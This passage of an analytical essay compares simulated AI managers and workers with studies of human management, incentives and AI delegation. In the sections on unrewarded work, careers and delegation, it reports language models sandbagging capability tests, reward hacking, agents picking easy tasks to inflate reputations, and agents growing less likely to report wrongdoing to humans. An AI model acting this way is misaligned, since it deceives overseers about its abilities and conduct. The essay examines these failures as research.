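Becoming a manager early doesn't prove that someone manages well. The company's rotations weren't randomised, although Minni's tests suggest that they were unrelated to the workers' characteristics. The 64% figure also depends on the assumption that the workers who moved would not have got the same raises anyway.

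The two studies differ on how much motivation matters, probably because the managers' jobs were so different. The laboratory managers had about 15 minutes, three subjects and a table of test scores. Minni's managers had to discover what people were good at, in a company with many different jobs. High-flyers spent 19% more time in one-to-one meetings, and their workers did more short projects outside their own teams, which let them try other work at little risk. Shu and Tian's manager gave workers a random goal for a whole episode for much the same reason.

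Many of the sideways moves in Minni's study presumably took workers out of the manager's own team, so another part of the company benefited. A manager that maximises its own profit, as in M3RL, has no reason to help a worker find a better job elsewhere, which would make it less useful than Minni's managers. Simulations of single teams may therefore underestimate how much good allocation is worth to a whole organisation.

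### People leading AI agents

Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, tested whether AI agents can stand in for human workers. Each of 249 leaders solved six puzzles with human teams and six with teams of language-model agents. The clues were divided among the leader and three followers, and the leader questioned the followers before estimating how likely each of five answers was. Leaders who did well with people also tended to do well with AI agents, with a correlation of 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for measurement error.

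In both settings, good leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth conversation. Expressing positive emotion was associated with better results only in human teams. Some leaders said that strong human followers were better at filtering information and sometimes suggested better approaches to the puzzles.

The leaders didn't assign any tasks, so the experiment provides no evidence about allocation. It supports using AI agents as test partners for measuring how well a person gathers information from a team. Because all the leaders were human, it doesn't show that a simulated manager behaves like a human one.

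### Jobs that change and results that need checking

The simulations also assume that somebody has already listed the tasks, which is often untrue in real organisations. The manager in Shu and Tian's Crafting world chooses from a fixed list of eight goals. Amy Wrzesniewski and Jane Dutton's *Crafting a Job* (2001) describes how employees change their own jobs. Some hospital cleaners, for example, treated helping patients and visitors as part of their work, while others did only the cleaning.

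*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out digital work, distinguishes tasks where the agent knows the relevant files, tools and rules in advance from tasks where it has to discover them. It also distinguishes jobs that end on delivery, such as a software fix that only has to pass its tests, from jobs that stay open because other people must approve the result or later events may require changes. Simulated jobs usually have fixed rules and end when the item is in the inventory.

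Leaving out the work of finding and defining tasks makes a central manager look better than it would be in practice. It also hides the contribution of workers who notice a task before the manager does.

Another common assumption is that the manager can check finished work perfectly and without effort. Even in the laboratory experiment, where a manager only had to ask two people sitting next to them, 13% of groups ended the task with someone working on a subject at least ten points ahead of the weakest subject. In the grocery chain, an average of 6.8% of products were out of stock at the end of a month, and a better manager reduced this by about 0.3 percentage points.

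Free checking makes hiring look more profitable than it is, and it can also change who should get the job. Suppose an item is worth 3 to the manager, and it pays a bonus of 1 for each delivery. A worker that always delivers earns the manager 2 per attempt, and one that delivers half the time earns it 1 on average. If checking each attempt costs the manager 0.5, these figures fall to 1.5 and 0.5, so the reliable worker is worth three times as much as the other instead of twice. A manager that pays for checks should rely more on proven workers, so simulations with free checks probably exaggerate the value of trying out new ones.

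### Work that nobody rewards

Most simulated workers can earn a bonus only by doing what the manager wants. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), considered workers with several duties, some hard to measure. Paying for the measured duties draws effort away from the others.

For example, suppose a quarryman will work six hours for a flat wage and doesn't mind how he divides them between cutting stone and checking it for cracks. The first three hours he spends on each task are worth 10 an hour to his employer, and any further hours are worth 2. If she asks him to divide his time equally, his work is worth 60. If she adds a bonus for each stone he cuts, he may spend eight hours cutting and none checking. His work is then worth 3 × 10 + 5 × 2 = 40, and she has to pay the bonus as well.

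A worker whose job includes both cutting and checking will do both only if an extra hour pays him the same in either. When the employer can't measure the checking, the only way to achieve this is to pay no bonus for cutting. Holmström and Milgrom used this to explain why many real contracts pay a fixed wage even when some results are easy to count.

Their theory also implies that an employer may do better to put the easily measured duties into one job and the others into another, so that she can offer a bonus for the first without drawing effort away from the second. Equally skilled workers should then specialise, for a reason unrelated to crowding or the shape of the team's reward. This reason can't arise in M3RL, where every job is equally easy to measure.

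Workers may also falsify the measure itself. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated on standardised tests in at least 4 to 5% of Chicago's elementary-school classrooms each year. The amount of cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

The simulations are biased in favour of strong incentives. A bonus that raises output in a simulation where only output matters may lower it in a real job, or only appear to raise it, if the job has hidden duties or workers can manipulate the measure.

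AI workers can have the same faults. *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a loophole in its objective, among the ways an AI agent can fail the person who delegated to it. It also cites experiments in which language models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. A manager that estimates workers' skills from their past performance, as M3RL's does, would record such a model as unskilled and stop giving it the job.

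### Careers and disagreements

Simulated workers rarely have careers. In *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), Holmström showed that people may work hard without a bonus because good results now will make future employers think they are capable. This incentive weakens as their record grows and employers become more certain of their ability. A simulation without careers may therefore overstate how much a manager needs to pay real workers, especially early in their careers.

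But careers can also make workers harder to manage. They give workers a reason to hold out for better pay and, when their prospects depend on a high success rate, to avoid difficult jobs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes AI agents avoiding difficult jobs in the same way, building a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. M3RL's separate records for each type of item would prevent only part of this, since a worker could still choose the items that were easiest to reach. Leaving out careers could therefore make the manager's results look either too good or too bad.

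Most simulations also have an agreed definition of success. Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), described a firm as a coalition of people who want different things and often never settle their differences. A firm under pressure both to keep production steady and to satisfy its customers may do one for a while and then the other. A manager trained on a single fixed reward avoids this problem because the researchers have already chosen the goal. Its score measures how well it pursues that goal, and may greatly overstate how satisfied a real organisation would be.

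### Changing the agents

Another way to test a simulated result is to see whether it holds with a different kind of agent. Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, built two versions of a house-building economy, one with agents trained by reinforcement learning and one with language-model agents. The reinforcement-learning version extended the AI Economist's world. In both versions, six agents gathered wood, stone and iron, and could build houses, trade them or trade building skill. Half the agents were experts, and the rest started as novices who could buy skill from them.

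Dizaji compared three ways of deciding which new resources to fund with taxes. Each agent could direct its own taxes, the agents could vote, or a central planner could decide.

| Agents | Measure | System with the highest result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by reinforcement learning | Houses built, relative to trades in houses and in skill | Voting |
| Language models, with a government that values equality | Houses built and skill traded | Central planner |
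| Language models, with a government that values productivity | Houses built, houses traded and skill traded | Each agent directs its own taxes |

Voting came first with the trained agents but in neither of the language-model settings. This could mean that the conclusion depends on the type of agent, but the evidence is too weak to tell. Dizaji used ratios for the trained agents and simple counts for the language models, whose results also changed with the government's aim. He ran each combination of settings only once, and he acknowledges that the 5,000 training steps for the reinforcement-learning agents may be too few for their behaviour to settle. To find out whether the type of agent matters, researchers would need to use the same measures for both types and repeat every setting many times.

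In a more controlled test, Shu and Tian replaced M3RL's rule-following workers with trained ones, and the manager still did well. However, neither kind of worker could plan ahead or deceive the manager.

### Why a learned policy can look better than it is

Even when the agents are realistic enough, their training method can produce misleading results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* contrasts economists, who usually try to work out from data what people want and how they respond, with reinforcement-learning researchers, who usually take the goal and the rules of the world as given and look for the best way to act. These researchers can generate as much data as their budget allows, but all of it comes from the simulator, so the policy they find is only as good as the simulator.

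According to the survey, the algorithms are also sensitive to their settings and starting points. In problems too large for a table of every state, they generally have no guarantee of finding the best policy. They can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong. Where exact methods were practical, they generally did as well as reinforcement learning or better in the survey's own simulations.

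When a simulation is used to compare contracts or taxes, a policy may look good only because the simulated agents haven't found a way around it. Agents did find ways around the rules in the smaller Coin Game, where new players found a better strategy than following the manager's recommendations, and in the AI Economist, where high earners learned to avoid tax. Real taxpayers have accountants and many more options, so they might avoid even more.

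Researchers can reduce this risk by repeatedly training new agents against a fixed policy, and by comparing learned policies with exact solutions in small cases. Zheng and colleagues made such a comparison when they checked their planner against Saez's formula in a simple economy. But these checks can show only that a policy is good for the simulated agents. To predict its effect on people, researchers also need data on how people respond.

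### What AI delegation needs besides assignment

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, treats choosing an AI agent as only one part of delegating a task. Whoever delegates the task also has to say what they want, decide what the agent is allowed to do, settle who is responsible for the result, and judge how far to trust the agent. The paper proposes ways to do these things but doesn't test them.

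Responsibility is hardest to settle when agents pass work on. Suppose you ask an AI assistant to arrange a trip. It hires a booking agent, which hires a payment agent that charges you twice. You have no agreement with the payment agent and may not know it exists. Under the proposal, each agent is responsible for everything it has accepted, including the parts it passes on. The assistant would have to answer to you for the double charge and could then make a claim against the booking agent. Each agent would also check the work of the one below it and pass a signed report up the chain.

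In a long chain this may not be enough, so the paper suggests "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for whatever happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority.

In the proposal, reputation is an agent's public record, and trust is one delegator's judgement of whether that agent suits a particular job. You might trust an agent to draft your emails but not to send them, because you can correct a draft but can't take back a sent message. Agents with a weaker record would get tighter limits and closer supervision. An agent that passes on part of a job would pass on only the permissions needed for that part.

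The paper also recommends dividing work according to how easily someone can check the results. If a piece is too vague or too demanding to check, the delegator should keep splitting it until each part has a test. This may conflict with dividing work for speed, because more pieces mean more handovers. For short, routine jobs with little at stake, the overhead of all these arrangements may exceed the value of delegating.

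Obedience can also become a weakness. In the feudal hierarchies that Ahilan and Dayan studied, workers helped their manager learn by following even its bad orders. In a long chain of deployed agents, a worker that accepts every permitted request may pass on a misunderstanding or a harmful instruction without question. The paper therefore recommends that agents challenge requests that are ambiguous in context, and warns that they may be reluctant to challenge a more capable agent. In the *Avalon-M1* experiments, agents generally refused to take part in serious wrongdoing, but as training went on they became less likely to report it to a human. An agent's refusal therefore doesn't guarantee that someone who can deal with the problem will hear about it.

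Human supervision has limits too. People who receive too many approval requests start to approve them without looking. The paper also warns against keeping a person in the chain only to take the blame for decisions they couldn't really control. And if AI agents do all the routine work, people may lose the skills they need to step in when something goes wrong.

Simulations could help answer some of these questions. For example, researchers could let M3RL's workers hire workers of their own and give the manager only the workers' reports of what happened. This would show how errors spread and how valuable checking is. It couldn't settle who should be liable, which depends on laws, contracts and what people consider fair.

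### What simple worlds are good for

A simulation can be useful without resembling a company, because it can isolate a cause in a way that studies of companies can't. Minni had to infer from job moves, pay and timing that allocation was responsible, because she couldn't stop some high-flyers from moving workers while keeping everything else the same. Shu and Tian could remove one part of their simulated manager and rerun the experiment.

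One success is also enough to show that something is possible. M3RL shows that a manager can learn to hire workers profitably without being told their skills or preferences. In 1971, Thomas Schelling similarly used simple models to show that a neighbourhood can become sharply segregated even if each household wants only a modest share of neighbours like itself. This meant that segregation alone isn't evidence of strong prejudice, though it didn't prove that any real city became segregated this way.

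A simulation can also refute a general claim. In Fruit Market, agents hardly traded at all until the researchers added a penalty for hunger, so agents don't always trade when both sides would gain. In Cleanup, the team of six sent too many agents to the river, so agents who share a reward don't always divide their work efficiently. These counterexamples refute only claims broad enough to cover artificial agents. Someone who believes that people will trade whenever both sides gain could reply that people learn differently.

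The experiments on human managers suggest a further test of the simulated results. Researchers could have a learned manager make the allocation decisions in the three-subject task, then compare its groups with those led by people. The workers would be human, with their own moods and motivation, but the task would still be simple enough to score. Until someone runs tests like this, the claims in the last column of the table below need evidence from outside the simulation.

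| Subject | A simulation can support | It can suggest | It cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what workers can do | A manager can learn skills and preferences from behaviour under the simulated rules | Giving workers time to finish a trial job reveals more than interrupting them | How long a manager needs to assess real employees |
| Bonuses | A contract changes what reward-seeking agents do | Paying slightly too much is safer than paying slightly too little | Bonuses will improve a job with duties that nobody measures |
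| Specialisation | A particular feature of the world makes specialists do better there | Crowded equipment favours specialists elsewhere too | A particular company should specialise more |
| Management | A manager improves a given team compared with stated alternatives | Managers help most when workers see little of the whole job | An AI manager would do better than a human one |
| Taxes and other rules | One policy beats another for agents trained in a stated way | People may look for a similar loophole | How much a policy would change a real economy |
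| Delegation to AI | A method works on the tasks and agents tested | Similar failures may occur in deployed systems | A deployed system is trustworthy, or a particular person should be liable for it |
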